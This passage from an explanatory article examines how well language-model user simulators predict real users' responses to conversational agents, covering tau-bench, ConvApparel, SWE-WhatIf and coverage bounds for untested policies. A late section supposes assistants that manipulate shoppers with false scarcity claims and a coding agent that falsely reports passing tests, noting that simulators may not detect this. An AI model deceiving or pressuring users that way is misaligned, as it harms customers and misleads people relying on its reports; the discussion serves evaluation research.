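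The study had 451 people play the customer, covering each of 165 tasks three times, and ran 31 simulators on the same tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2 throughout, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Its success rate was higher when most general-purpose models played the customer, and was 77.8% with one of them.

Zhou and colleagues attribute this to simulated customers being too easy to serve. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were three words or shorter, compared with 29% of people's. In the air purifier task, a person identified himself with just a name and postal code, was unsure which order he meant, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o answered in full sentences, specified the order and the refund method, and finished in three. People were also more likely to blame the agent when something went wrong, while simulated customers tended to suggest another approach. The study did not test these habits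 separately, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the higher success rate.

Four models fine-tuned to imitate people instead lowered the agent's success rate below 63.6%. Zhou and colleagues suspect that these models followed the task instructions poorly, which would make the agent fail for reasons unrelated to realism.

To measure how well each simulator predicts success, the study groups the tasks by difficulty and computes an expected calibration error:

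ECE = Σ<sub>*b*</sub> (*n<sub>b</sub>*/*N*) |*s*<sub>sim</sub>(*b*) − *s*<sub>human</sub>(*b*)|,

where *n<sub>b</sub>* is the number of tasks in difficulty group *b*, *N* is the total, and *s*<sub>sim</sub>(*b*) and *s*<sub>human</sub>(*b*) are the agent's success rates in that group with simulated and real customers. If a simulator is 10 points too high on the easier half of the tasks and 10 points too low on the harder half, its overall average is exactly right but its calibration error is 0.10.

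The study also combines several measures into a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100:

USI = (*D*<sub>1</sub> + *D*<sub>2</sub> + *D*<sub>3</sub> + *D*<sub>4</sub> + 100(1 − ECE) + 100(1 − MAE))/6.

*D*<sub>1</sub> to *D*<sub>4</sub> cover communication style, how customers give information, how they ask for clarification and how they react to errors. Each is the average score over several features, such as the share of polite messages. If the value of a feature is *M* for the simulator and *H* for people, its score is 200 × min(*M*, *H*)/(*M* + *H*). GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, so the score is 48. MAE is the mean absolute error of the simulator's survey ratings of the agent, compared with people's ratings in the same survey.

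The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The human baseline, from comparing the three groups of participants with one another, was 92.7.

A composite index like this can hide the measure that matters most to a developer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest calibration error of all 31 simulators, 0.081, equal to the human baseline. By Williams's standard, it would be a strong candidate for the best simulator, but it ranked 28th on the index, with a score of 60.3. GPT-5.1 ranked fourth, with 73.5, although its calibration error was more than twice as large, at 0.172. The difference between the two calibration errors changes the index by only 1.5 points, because the error has a weight of one sixth and most simulators have similar values. Zhou and colleagues themselves advise reporting the components separately.

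They also tried to improve a simulator, GPT-5-mini, by telling it to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, it became less polite, as intended, but its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29 and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Whether a simulator predicts "success" also depends on who defines it. Participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the cases that τ-bench's program recorded as failures, and failed or only partly done in 33% of the cases it recorded as successes. Some participants may have missed the agent's mistakes, while the program may have rejected acceptable solutions. Either way, a simulator could predict the official success rate perfectly and still poorly predict whether customers think the agent helped them. The simulated customer's opinion is not a good substitute for a real customer's. GPT-5.1's ratings of the agent were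 higher than people's by 55% of the scale for human-likeness and 18% for overall performance.

### What role-playing participants can show

The people in the τ-bench study were also pretending, since they followed written instructions and had no air purifier to return. Williams chose his telephone service partly to avoid this problem, because paid participants do not suffer when a system fails. A real customer might give up sooner, or argue longer because money is involved.

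Participants playing a role can also misread the instructions or forget a detail that a real customer would know, and the agent may then fail through no fault of its own. Real customers might therefore succeed with the agent more often than the 63.6% suggests. However, the study's quality control could have raised this figure. A language model removed sessions in which a participant had played the part badly, and in a check on 51 sessions it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher considered acceptable. If careless or uncooperative participants were more likely to have their sessions removed, the remaining participants would be easier to serve than the full group.

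Despite these problems, the finding that simulators behave differently from people with the same instructions still holds. But the problems make it uncertain whether a simulator that matched the participants would also predict how an agent performs with real customers.

### Differences between groups of users

A simulator can be accurate for some people but not others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria attempt 18 of τ-bench's shopping tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. They recruited about 40 people for most groups, each of whom did four tasks. The American participants were white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), in three age groups.

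With simulated customers, the agent succeeded on 50% of these tasks. The table shows its results with American participants.

| Participants | Success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 0.117 |
| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 0.203 |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 0.145 |
| AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 0.205 |

The simulated average was almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English but more than 10 points too high for AAVE speakers. The gap between the two groups remained significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The study does not establish that dialect causes the gap, since the groups also differed in race and perhaps in other ways. Outside the United States, where all participants were under 35, the differences in success rate were not significant.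 The calibration error was larger for Indian participants (0.189) than for Americans of the same age who spoke Standard American English (0.130).

The study's finding about difficulty needs more caution, because Seshadri and colleagues defined the hardest tasks as those the agent failed in all five simulated attempts. Its success rate on these tasks was therefore 0% with simulated customers, compared with 30.8% with Americans. An agent that normally completes a task one time in five still has a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row, so some of the gap comes from the selection. New simulated attempts at the same tasks would give a fairer comparison. Zhou and colleagues reduced the problem by averaging difficulty over all their simulators. The selection affects the comparison between dialects less, because both groups attempted the same tasks.

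A change that improves the simulator for one group can make it worse for another. Telling it to be less polite lowered the calibration error for AAVE speakers by 0.049 but raised it for speakers of Standard American English by 0.024. Giving simulated customers an Indian name and city lowered the error for Indians by 0.079, but giving them a Kenyan name and city raised the error for Kenyans by 0.086.

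Conversations with simulated customers may fail for different reasons than conversations with people, even when the success rates match. In 45 failed conversations with simulated customers, the researchers blamed the agent alone 48.9% of the time and the customer alone 40%. With people, they blamed the agent in 24.5% of failures and the customer in 62.2%. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would focus on the agent's mistakes and could overlook the need to handle customers who misunderstand or leave things out.

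### The right score or the right order

A simulator that inflates success rates can still compare agents correctly if it inflates every agent's rate by the same amount. The comparison can be wrong if one agent benefits more than another. Suppose agent A asks customers for missing details and succeeds with 70% of real customers, while agent B does not ask and succeeds with 64%. Simulated customers who volunteer everything might raise A to 75% and B to 78%, because B no longer needs to ask. The simulator then overstates A's rate by 5 points and B's by 14, and this 9-point difference is enough to reverse A's real lead of 6 points.

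If a simulator's scores are never wrong by more than ε, it correctly orders any two agents whose real scores differ by more than 2ε. If the τ-bench simulators are typically wrong by 10 points, the correct order is guaranteed, at best, only for agents more than 20 points apart. A simulator can still order closer agents correctly if its errors are similar for both.

The two τ-bench studies do not show how often this happens, because people talked to only one agent in each. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and got a similar ranking of simulators, but only simulated customers talked to that agent. They recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people try a smaller set of tasks to check whether the agents rank the same way.

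*SimulatorArena* (2025) compares several assistants that help with math problems or document writing. It calculates the correlation between ratings from simulated and real interactions at three levels: single conversations, groups of conversations (such as one assistant's work on math problems of similar difficulty), and whole assistants. The paper focuses on groups because ratings of single conversations are noisy and each assistant as a whole provides only one data point. Correlation at any of these levels reflects only relative performance, so it would not change if every simulated rating were two points too high.

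*Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* ranked nine recommenders by how satisfied real users said they were. A simulator based on a language model reproduced this ranking more reliably than an agenda-based one, but it still had difficulty with such a diverse set of systems. This is a concern because developers often want to compare systems of different designs. The study also found that users' satisfaction had little relation to the performance scores earlier papers had reported for these recommenders, so a simulator that reproduced those scores would have been a poor predictor of satisfaction.

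### Good for training, poor for evaluation

Bernard and Balog found that the more lifelike simulators were often worse at reproducing users' success rate. In one of their five comparisons, the simulator that exactly matched the reference users' success rate was the least lifelike of the four, both in its replies to each system action and in its full sequences of actions.

That perfect match seems to come from their formula for deciding whether a dialogue succeeded. The formula adds up points for the user's patience, the user's attitude and the system's last action. Patient, positive users score above the threshold whatever happens in the dialogue, and so do the neutral users who served as the reference in this comparison. Both groups therefore had a 100% success rate, even though they behaved differently. A similar problem would arise with a real service that has a very high success rate,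 because a simulated user who is always satisfied would predict that rate well.

In the restaurant experiment of Shi and colleagues, crowd workers tested all six systems. The first column below shows how well each simulator worked for training, measured by the share of crowd workers' problems that the resulting system solved. The other two columns show how well it worked for evaluation, based on comparing its results for the six systems with the crowd workers' results. Ties do not count as correct.

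| Simulator | Problems solved by the system trained on it | Pairs of systems in the right order | Average error in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, templates | 81.4% | 11 of 15 | 28.9 points |
| Rules, real sentences | 90.6% | 11 of 15 | 31.9 points |
| Rules, generated text | 90.4% | 13 of 15 | 26.0 points |
| Learned, templates | 78.1% | 7 of 15 | 13.4 points |
| Learned, real sentences | 82.3% | 11 of 15 | 9.5 points |
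| Learned, all in one model | 60.7% | 8 of 15 | 9.3 points |

Training with the rule-based simulator that used real users' sentences produced the best system, but this simulator was the worst at predicting success rates. Three of the six systems succeeded with it less than a quarter of the time, and that difficulty may have made it useful for training. The simulator that learned everything in one model had the smallest average error in predicting them, but training with it produced by far the worst system. It gave all six systems success rates between 70% and 84%, which kept its errors small but made good and bad systems look alike.

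These figures come from six systems and a single task, so they are only a rough guide to which kind of simulator to choose. Human ratings of the simulated dialogues would not have helped much either. Ten volunteers who read the dialogues gave their highest overall rating, 4.74 out of 5, to the learned simulator with templates, but the system trained on it ranked fifth of six with the crowd workers.

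## How can a simulator be tested on a system that its data did not cover?

A shop can't compare simulated customers with real ones on an assistant that no real customer has used. But it can approximate that test with two assistants for which it has human data. It builds the simulator only from sessions with assistant A, runs it with assistant B, and compares the result with sessions in which people used B. Meshi and colleagues call this counterfactual validation.

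### Comparing changes instead of levels

Suppose 20% of real customers leave without buying when they use assistant A, and 35% leave when they use assistant B. A tester runs two simulators with both assistants.

| Customers | Leave with A | Leave with B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 20% | 35% | +15 points |
| Simulator 1 | 20% | 21% | +1 point |
| Simulator 2 | 30% | 45% | +15 points |

Simulator 1 matches A's log perfectly but misses nearly all of the effect of switching to B. Simulator 2 fits A's log less well but predicts the effect exactly. A developer who sees from A's log that Simulator 2's figures are 10 points too high can also subtract 10 points from them.

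The quantity of interest is therefore the difference between two changes. If *H* is the value of a measure for people and *S* its value for simulated users, the error is

(*S*<sub>B</sub> − *S*<sub>A</sub>) − (*H*<sub>B</sub> − *H*<sub>A</sub>).

It is −14 points for Simulator 1 and 0 for Simulator 2.

*Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a simulator learns its data perfectly but fails to predict how a new system would change purchases. System A recommends one of two items at random. Customers buy the better item 80% of the time and the worse one 20% of the time, so half of the recorded sessions end in a purchase. The developer labels each session with its outcome and trains a model to act out whichever label it receives. To reproduce the log, half of the simulated customers get the label "buys". System B always recommends the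 better item, which would raise the real purchase rate to 80%. The simulated rate stays at 50%, because each simulated customer's outcome is fixed before the system recommends anything.

A simulator can also get the direction of a change right but underestimate its size. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, 2026) compared language models' responses with people's in an archive of headline tests from the website Upworthy. The models' raw responses recovered only 39% of the effect on people. Calibrating them against human responses closed the gap, but this relies on assumptions that Persson considers hardest to justify where simulation would be most useful.

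### Are they still the same users?

A change in behavior measures the effect of the system only if the same kind of people used both versions. In an experiment with real users, random assignment makes the two groups comparable. A simulator seems to make this even easier, since the tester can give both runs the same description of a person.

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, argue that a description of the user is not enough to keep the simulated user the same across systems, because a language model uses the whole conversation to fill in whatever the description leaves out. Suppose the description is "a 30-year-old man" and the system is a health coach. The model may start to play a serious athlete if the coach discusses exercise in technical terms, and someone less active if the coach speaks more generally. If the simulated man is happier with the second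 coach, that coach may be better, or the model may be playing someone easier to please.

To detect such drift, Lin and colleagues ask simulated users about things that the system could not have changed, such as their race or citizenship. They calculate the total variation distance between the answers under the two systems. This distance should be close to zero, apart from sampling error.

In one experiment, an assistant instructed to be either positive or negative about a book or film discussed it with simulated users. Many of the models simulating users gave noticeably different answers to the background questions in the two conditions. Adding details to the user description often reduced this drift, especially when the details were relevant to the topic. In a separate survey experiment, adding general facts such as region and income at first increased the drift for several models. This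 check needs no human data, so a developer could run it before comparing the simulator with people. Passing it doesn't show that the simulated reaction is realistic.

### Two shopping assistants

ConvApparel's 4,146 conversations provide the human data for the comparison. The 897 participants shopped as if for themselves, and for each task the software randomly assigned them a helpful assistant (80% of the time) or an unhelpful one.

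Meshi and colleagues instructed the unhelpful assistant to slightly misinterpret a keyword, dwell on the customer's least important requirement, insert "fun facts" and return to questions that the customer had already answered. Its product search was also worse because they had indexed only part of the information about each product. They did not tell participants that there were two assistants, but did warn them that the prototype they were using might perform poorly. The warning may have made participants more patient than ordinary customers.

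After each conversation, participants went back through it turn by turn and ticked how they had felt. They also rated the conversation as a whole. The table shows how often they chose some of the options.

| Rating | Helpful assistant | Unhelpful assistant | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 0.38 | 0.23 | −0.15 |
| Frustrated | 0.06 | 0.16 | +0.10 |
| Confused | 0.06 | 0.10 | +0.04 |
| Conversation felt natural | 0.59 | 0.49 | −0.10 |

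The changes in satisfaction and frustration are very unlikely to be due to chance. Participants also accepted 10.8% fewer recommendations from the unhelpful assistant, but that difference was not statistically significant. The size of the real change is therefore too uncertain to be a good target for a simulator.

People's behavior changed less than their feelings did. According to figures from Tennenholtz and colleagues, conversations about shoes averaged 3.59 turns with the helpful assistant and 3.57 with the unhelpful one. A simulated shopper that ignored the assistant would predict that change almost perfectly. A measure can test a simulator's ability to adapt only if it changes for real people.

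### Training on one assistant and testing on the other

Meshi and colleagues ran 300 conversations between each assistant and each of the prompted, example-based and fine-tuned simulators described earlier. They compared the simulators with people on 11 measures, including the number of turns and how often users stated a preference or rejected a product.

When the examples and training data came from both assistants, the example-based simulator was closer to people than the prompted one on 9 of the 11 measures with the helpful assistant and on 10 with the unhelpful one. The fine-tuned simulator was closer than the prompted one on 8 measures with the helpful assistant and on 9 with the unhelpful one.

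For the counterfactual test, the example-based and fine-tuned simulators were given only conversations with the helpful assistant, then run with the unhelpful one. The table shows the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between simulated users and people who used the unhelpful assistant, for six of the measures. The last column is a human baseline, the distance between two groups of 300 real conversations with the helpful assistant.

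| Measure | Prompted | Example-based | Fine-tuned | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.872 | 0.649 | 0.436 | 0.033 |
| Number of words | 0.755 | 0.557 | 0.154 | 0.045 |
| Stating a preference | 0.838 | 0.500 | 0.243 | 0.017 |
| Accepting a product | 0.201 | 0.102 | 0.015 | 0.095 |
| Rejecting a product | 0.115 | 0.028 | 0.088 | 0.029 |
| Greeting or thanking | 0.068 | 0.147 | 0.177 | 0.079 |

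The example-based simulator was closer to people than the prompted one on 10 of the 11 measures, and the fine-tuned simulator was closer than the prompted one on 9. The paper's text describes the example-based simulator as generalizing better than the fine-tuned one, but in its table the fine-tuned one is closer to people on 8 measures. Both are still far from the human baseline on conversation length.

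There was too little data to fine-tune a simulator in the opposite direction, from the unhelpful assistant to the helpful one. But an example-based simulator whose examples came only from conversations with the unhelpful assistant resembled users of the helpful assistant more closely than the prompted simulator did on 9 of 11 measures.

The simulator fine-tuned only on conversations with the helpful assistant matched users of the unhelpful one better than the simulator fine-tuned on both, on 8 of the 11 measures. Relevant data should help, so chance differences between training runs may be large enough to affect these comparisons. People also behaved similarly with the two assistants, so a simulator that closely matches users of the helpful assistant will match users of the unhelpful one fairly well even if it doesn't adapt at all.

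The distances in the table also measure how closely simulators matched people with the unhelpful assistant, not how closely their behavior changed in the same way after the switch. A simulator whose conversations are always three turns too long would score badly even if it reacted correctly to the switch. Meshi and colleagues do plot the changes. The example-based and fine-tuned simulators became more frustrated, asked for clarification more often and accepted fewer recommendations, as people did. Meshi and colleagues found that the prompted simulator stayed "unnaturally polite and patient", although its prompt said that its mood should worsen if it made no progress. The plots are good evidence about the direction of the changes. Calculating the error in each change, with its margin of uncertainty, would show whether the simulators also got the size right.

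### Who decides whether a simulated user is frustrated?

A simulated shopper can't report how it really felt, so Meshi and colleagues had a language model read both real and simulated conversations and rate the user's satisfaction and frustration. Real participants had reported their own feelings, so the researchers could check the model's ratings against those reports. They used Kendall's τ, a correlation that is 0 when two sets of ratings are unrelated and 1 when they put everything in the same order.

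| Ratings compared | Satisfaction | Frustration |
|---|---|---|
| Language model and the users themselves | 0.165 | 0.168 |
| Human readers and the users themselves | 0.155 | 0.12 |
| Language model and human readers | 0.579 | 0.485 |

The judge agreed only weakly with the users, but human readers did no better, so the users' writing probably left out much of what they felt. The judge also exaggerated the difference between the two assistants.

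Using the same judge for real and simulated conversations removes some of this error only if the judge makes the same mistakes with both. Real shoppers may be annoyed and say nothing, while a language model playing an annoyed shopper tends to say so. If so, the judge would miss more frustration among the real shoppers. The counterfactual test therefore shows whether simulated users express frustration as people do, which is weaker than showing that they react to the same things.

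### Thirteen shopping assistants

Meshi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of bad assistant, and that people might react differently to a repetitive or overly formal one. Tennenholtz and colleagues extended the dataset with ten new shoe-shopping assistants, each with its own style, and again recorded real people using them. They trained simulators on nine of the 13 shoe assistants and tested them on the other four.

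Two of the four differ sharply. One is a wordy, academic expert, and the other is a "matchmaker" that says as little as possible. The table shows how users' behavior changed from the expert to the matchmaker. The standard simulator received a label based on a whole recorded conversation, as in the purchase example. The improved simulator chose a mood and an intention at each turn, based only on the conversation so far. It also received the assistant's instructions.

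| Users | Words per turn | Conversations with negative sentiment | Conversations in which the user refined the request step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | −0.3 | −1.5 points | +9.6 points |
| Standard simulator | +16.6 | +8.8 points | −3.7 points |
| Improved simulator | −0.3 | −1.4 points | +9.7 points |

People wrote about 12 words per turn to both assistants. The standard simulator wrote 9 words per turn to the expert and 25 to the matchmaker, so it overreacted to the change of assistant. A test that only checked whether simulated users react to a new assistant would have missed this. Of the changes in human behavior, only the increase in refining is clearly larger than sampling error.

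The improved simulator's results are impressive, but it was given the assistants' instructions, which a tester may not always have because companies often keep them secret. The simulators also talked to a model trained to imitate the assistants, while people had talked to the assistants themselves. This difference could account for some of the remaining errors or some of the agreement.

Labels can also make a simulator insensitive to the assistant. When users were labeled as ending up frustrated, 75% to 78% of simulated users became frustrated with each of the four assistants, compared with 8% to 13% of people. Tennenholtz and colleagues suggest describing the user's patience instead and letting the conversation determine the rest. Impatient simulated users became frustrated in 39% of conversations with the expert but 10% with an assistant designed to be empathetic. This difference is plausible,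 but checking it would require a group of people known to be impatient.

### Replaying a recorded session with a different agent

Recording people with a second system is expensive. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) presents a test that needs only existing recordings. It uses 89 real sessions in which people worked with coding agents, which are programs that edit and run code on request. The aim is to replay a session with a new agent while a simulator plays the original user.

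Resending the user's recorded messages doesn't work. If the user once wrote "undo that", the message makes no sense to an agent that never made the mistake. SWE-WhatIf therefore builds a model of what the user wanted. It contains:

- the user's intents, such as having a bug fixed;
- the criteria for satisfying each one, for instance that the fix must not skip a failing test;
- the conditions under which the user raises or drops an intent.

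In one session, a user asked for a change to a command's help text. A review of the change suggested adding a hint for users, and the user asked for it to be added if that was a small job. SWE-WhatIf records the hint as an intent that arises only if a review suggests it. The simulated user asked for the hint in a replay where the new agent's review suggested it, and did not ask in a replay where the review didn't.

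After each agent turn, a language model checks which criteria and conditions are met. The program then updates the list of intents, and a language model writes the next message in the user's style.

Kim and colleagues compared this simulator with three others in three tests. In the replication test, each simulator continued a recorded conversation, and a language model scored the reply's similarity to the real one from 0 to 100. The robustness test repeated this with the messages paraphrased and some merged. In the adaptation test, one agent had instructions to repeat the actions that the real user had objected to, and another to avoid them. If the simulated user is realistic, the second agent should do better.

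"Better" combines success with the effort demanded of the user:

score = percentage of goals met × (*n*<sub>real</sub> + 1) ÷ (*n*<sub>sim</sub> + 1),

where *n*<sub>real</sub> and *n*<sub>sim</sub> are the numbers of messages the real and simulated users sent after the opening request. If the real user sent five and the agent meets 80% of the goals, it scores 120 when the simulated user needs three messages and 60 when the simulated user needs seven. The win rate is how often the agent that avoids the actions gets the higher score, with ties counting as half.

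| Simulator | Replication, one reply | Replication, three replies | Robustness | Adaptation (win rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-prompted | 26.3 | 24.8 | 25.2 | 55.1% |
| SWE-Interact | 35.0 | 31.4 | 33.1 | 50.6% |
| SWE-Together | 51.3 | 40.4 | 44.7 | 55.6% |
| SWE-WhatIf | 53.2 | 44.9 | 45.1 | 66.3% |

Among these simulators, similarity to real replies did not closely track win rate. SWE-Together and SWE-WhatIf scored almost the same at reproducing single replies (51.3 and 53.2), but their win rates were 55.6% and 66.3%. Only SWE-WhatIf's win rate was significantly above the 50% expected from guessing, and the study did not test whether the two win rates differed significantly from each other. The goal-prompted simulator's replies were only about half as similar to real ones as SWE-Together's, yet its win rate was practically the same as SWE-Together's.

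SWE-Together simulates the user with a script of recorded messages and conditions for sending each one. This helps when the conversation follows the recording. When the agent did something else, no scripted message fitted, so the simulated user mostly accepted the work or told the agent to carry on. In 96% of SWE-Together's replays, the simulated user let the agent continue at least once where the real user had stepped in, compared with 6% for SWE-WhatIf. But in 52% of SWE-WhatIf's replays, the simulated user asked for work that the real user had never requested.

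### The missing human on the new path

None of the users in the 89 sessions worked with the new agents. Kim and colleagues assume that a user who objected to an action would not have objected if the agent had avoided it. That is reasonable for a single action, but the user might have found something else to criticize. The simulator rules this out, because it ignores anything the recorded user never reacted to. If the more careful agent makes a new kind of mistake, the simulated user won't complain, and the shorter conversation raises the agent's score.

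Even a user who never replied might produce a win rate above 50%, because an agent that avoids known mistakes may reach more of the goals without help. Running the test with a silent user would show how much of the 66.3% depends on the simulator's replies.

Kim and colleagues had 16 users of coding agents read replays of their own sessions with three different agents. The users marked 49% of the simulated replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them. Three said their simulated selves kept insisting on a point they would have dropped. These replays come closer than the recordings to testing the simulator on a new conversation path, but the users only had to recognize a plausible reply, which is easier than predicting what they would have written.

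SWE-WhatIf also ranked five models as coding agents. Its ranking agreed with one based on real users' sessions for nine of the ten pairs of models, and SWE-Together's published ranking agreed for eight.

ConvApparel can show that a simulator reacts wrongly to a new assistant, because it includes people's actual reactions to that assistant. SWE-WhatIf has no record of the correct reaction, so it can only show that a simulator fails to distinguish two agents that the user would probably have distinguished. Passing either test is evidence about how the simulator would perform with other systems that differ from the old one in similar ways.

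### An unhelpful assistant is not a manipulative one

Customers can usually tell when an assistant is unhelpful. For example, they get annoyed when they ask for burgundy sneakers and get a fact about rubber soles instead. A simulator can learn from ordinary logs that people complain when they don't get what they asked for, and this may be enough to pass ConvApparel's test.

Manipulation often works because the user doesn't notice it. If an assistant falsely claims that only one pair is left, a customer who believes it may buy sooner and be pleased to have been in time. That customer would be no more frustrated than before and might be more satisfied. To predict this, a simulator must accurately predict how often people believe the claim and what they do when they believe it. We can learn little about either from how people react to poor service.

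Some of the shopping assistants came close to manipulation. The unhelpful one had instructions to guide customers toward something near what they had asked for, or "simply wear them down", and one of the newer assistants was a mild upseller. The reported measures cover how people talked, how they felt and whether they found something to buy, but not whether an assistant talked anyone into a product they would later regret.

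SWE-WhatIf has a more direct problem with deception, because it treats a result as accepted unless the user objected to it. If an agent falsely told a user that all the tests passed, and the user believed it, the simulator would learn that this user was satisfied.

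## Why does matching the logs not settle how users respond to other policies?

Suppose a shop's old assistant sent only ordinary messages, such as "These also come in black." A new assistant may also send the pressure message "Only one pair left, so buy now." In both of the shop's simulators, 40% of customers buy at once after an ordinary message, the same share as among real customers. After the pressure message, 12% buy at once in one simulator and 60% in the other.

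The 12% simulator predicts that pressure would reduce the shop's sales, while the 60% simulator predicts that it would increase them by half. The shop can't tell from the log which prediction is right, because no customer in the log received the message.

### Actions that the log never contains

Let *s* be the situation (everything that has happened so far), *a* the assistant's action and *u* the customer's response. The probability of finding this combination in the log is

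*P*<sub>log</sub>(*s*, *a*, *u*) = *P*(*s*) × μ(*a* | *s*) × *P*(*u* | *s*, *a*),

where *P*(*s*) is how often the situation arises, μ is the logging policy, and *P*(*u* | *s*, *a*) is how customers respond. A simulator replaces only *P*(*u* | *s*, *a*) with its own prediction. If the assistant never takes action *a* in situation *s*, then μ(*a* | *s*) is zero, and the whole product is zero whatever the simulator predicts. Changing 12% to 60% has no effect on the distribution of logged sessions.

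Comparing statistics, measuring a divergence or training a discriminator on such sessions therefore can't tell the two simulators apart. Collecting more data with the same policy wouldn't help either. Williams conceded a version of this point, writing that, in theory, his results for one telephone service did not extend to a new one.

Now suppose the old assistant did send the pressure message, in 1 of every 1,000 sessions chosen at random. The two simulators differ only in those sessions, so the total variation distance between them is

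0.001 × |0.60 − 0.12| = 0.00048.

The best possible classifier has an accuracy of one half plus half this distance, or 50.024%. The table shows how the figures change if the assistant sends the message more often.

| Sessions with the pressure message | Distance between the simulators | Accuracy of the best classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00048 | 50.024% |
| Half | 0.24 | 62% |
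| All | 0.48 | 74% |

If real customers comply 12% of the time, these are also the figures for telling the 60% simulator from real customers.

A few pressure messages are still much better than none, provided the tester looks at them separately. A log of 10,000 sessions would contain about ten. If the tester chooses the 60% simulator whenever at least four of those ten customers comply, the choice will be wrong about 2% of the time when the true compliance rate is 12%, and about 5% of the time when it is 60%. The overall purchase rate is a far weaker test because the simulators differ on it by only 0.048 percentage points. The tester would need about four million real sessions to reduce the standard error to half that difference.

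Coverage requires μ(*a* | *s*) to be above zero wherever the target policy might take action *a* in situation *s*. It isn't enough for the action to appear somewhere in the log. If the old assistant pressured only returning customers, the log has no examples of how new customers respond to pressure.

Taken literally, this condition almost never holds for a chatbot, because most of its messages have never occurred before in exactly the same words and context. Developers have to group messages into kinds, such as questions and pressure, and assume that people respond alike to messages of the same kind. Before counting anything, they must judge whether people respond to "stocks are low" the way they respond to "buy now or lose it".

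Simulators make conflicting predictions about real policy changes, as they did in the A/B test of product rankings. Checks against live results are rare. *UserArena* compares seven recommender benchmarks and lists only itself as including such a check.

### How much can the error grow?

If the log covers every action the target policy might take, a match with the log does limit the simulator's error under that policy. Let *e*(*s*, *a*) be the total variation distance between real and simulated responses to action *a* in situation *s*. The average error under the logging policy is

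*E*<sub>log</sub> = Σ *P*(*s*) μ(*a* | *s*) *e*(*s*, *a*),

where the sum runs over all situations and actions. The average error under the target policy π has the same form, with π in place of μ. Multiplying and dividing each term by μ gives

*E*<sub>target</sub> = Σ *P*(*s*) μ(*a* | *s*) × [π(*a* | *s*)/μ(*a* | *s*)] × *e*(*s*, *a*) ≤ *W* × *E*<sub>log</sub>,

where *W* is the largest value of the ratio in brackets. In words, the error under the target policy is at most the largest probability ratio times the error under the logging policy.

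If the old assistant sends the pressure message in 1 session in 1,000 and the new one sends it in all of them, *W* is 1,000, and an error of 0.00048 on the log can become 0.48. It does here, because the 60% simulator's whole error lies in its response to that message. If the new assistant sends the message in 1 session in 100, *W* is only 10 and the error is at most 0.0048. A good match with the log is therefore evidence that the simulator will be accurate under small policy changes. If the log never contains the message, *W* is infinite and the bound places no limit on the error.

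In a longer session, the ratios multiply. Suppose the old assistant decides at each turn, as if by tossing a coin, whether to ask a question, and the new assistant always asks one. The ratio is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 at each turn, and after ten turns it is

2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024.

Only 1 in 1,024 logged ten-turn sessions would consist entirely of questions. A log the size of ConvApparel, with 4,146 conversations, would contain about four such sessions even if every conversation lasted ten turns.

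The bound also holds for the total variation distance between whole sessions. If a simulator's ten-turn sessions are within 0.001 of real ones under the old assistant, the bound under the new one is 1.02. Total variation distance can't exceed 1, so this bound doesn't limit the simulator's error under the new assistant.

These are worst cases, and a simulator can stay accurate over a long session. If its error is at most 1% at each turn, in every history that the new assistant produces, its total error over ten turns is at most 10%. But a log from the old assistant contains few of those histories, so the tester can't verify the 1% bound.

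Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that errors can compound in this way for simulators that receive a label based on a whole recorded conversation. They looked for the effect in conversations with the four shoe-shopping assistants they had kept out of the training data. They measured the variance of the total number of words a simulated customer writes, divided by the variance for real customers.

| Simulator | 2 turns | 3 turns | 4 turns | 5 turns | 6 or more turns |
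|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label from the whole conversation | 1.76 | 2.36 | 3.52 | 4.89 | 7.19 |
| Mood and intention chosen at each turn | 1.14 | 1.15 | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.44 |

Neither of these simulators saw the assistants' instructions, so the slower growth in the bottom row comes from the simulator's design. Word counts only indirectly measure the ratios in the theorem, but the table shows that some simulators get worse over a conversation much faster than others.

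### When the old system chose whom to pressure

So far, the old assistant sent its rare pressure messages at random. Suppose instead that it sent them only to customers who were about to leave, and that 12% of them complied. The 12% simulator now matches the log and the 60% simulator does not. But the customers might really behave like this:

| Customers | Share of all customers | Buy after an ordinary message | Buy after a pressure message |
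|---|---|---|---|
| About to leave | 20% | 4% | 12% |
| Others | 80% | 49% | 72% |
| All | 100% | 40% | 60% |

Pressure messages make both groups of customers buy more, and sending them to everyone would raise the purchase rate by 20 points. In the log, however, pressure seems to reduce purchases by 28 points, because 12% of customers buy after a pressure message and about 40% buy otherwise. The 60% simulator is right about the new policy, even though it seems inconsistent with the log.

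The reason for the assistant's choice also affects the customer's response, which statisticians call confounding. If the log records which customers were about to leave, a simulator can account for that and predict their responses correctly, but it will still have no examples of how the others react to pressure. If the log doesn't record who was about to leave, we can't even compare responses among those customers.

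A model can also get the direction of an effect wrong when the log records everything relevant. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Environment Model Learning*, give the example of a ball that a controller tries to keep near a height of 62.5. If the ball is at height *y* and the controller pushes it upward with strength *a*, its next height is *y* + *a*, plus some random noise. The controller pushes harder when the ball is lower:

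*a* = (62.5 − *y*)/15.

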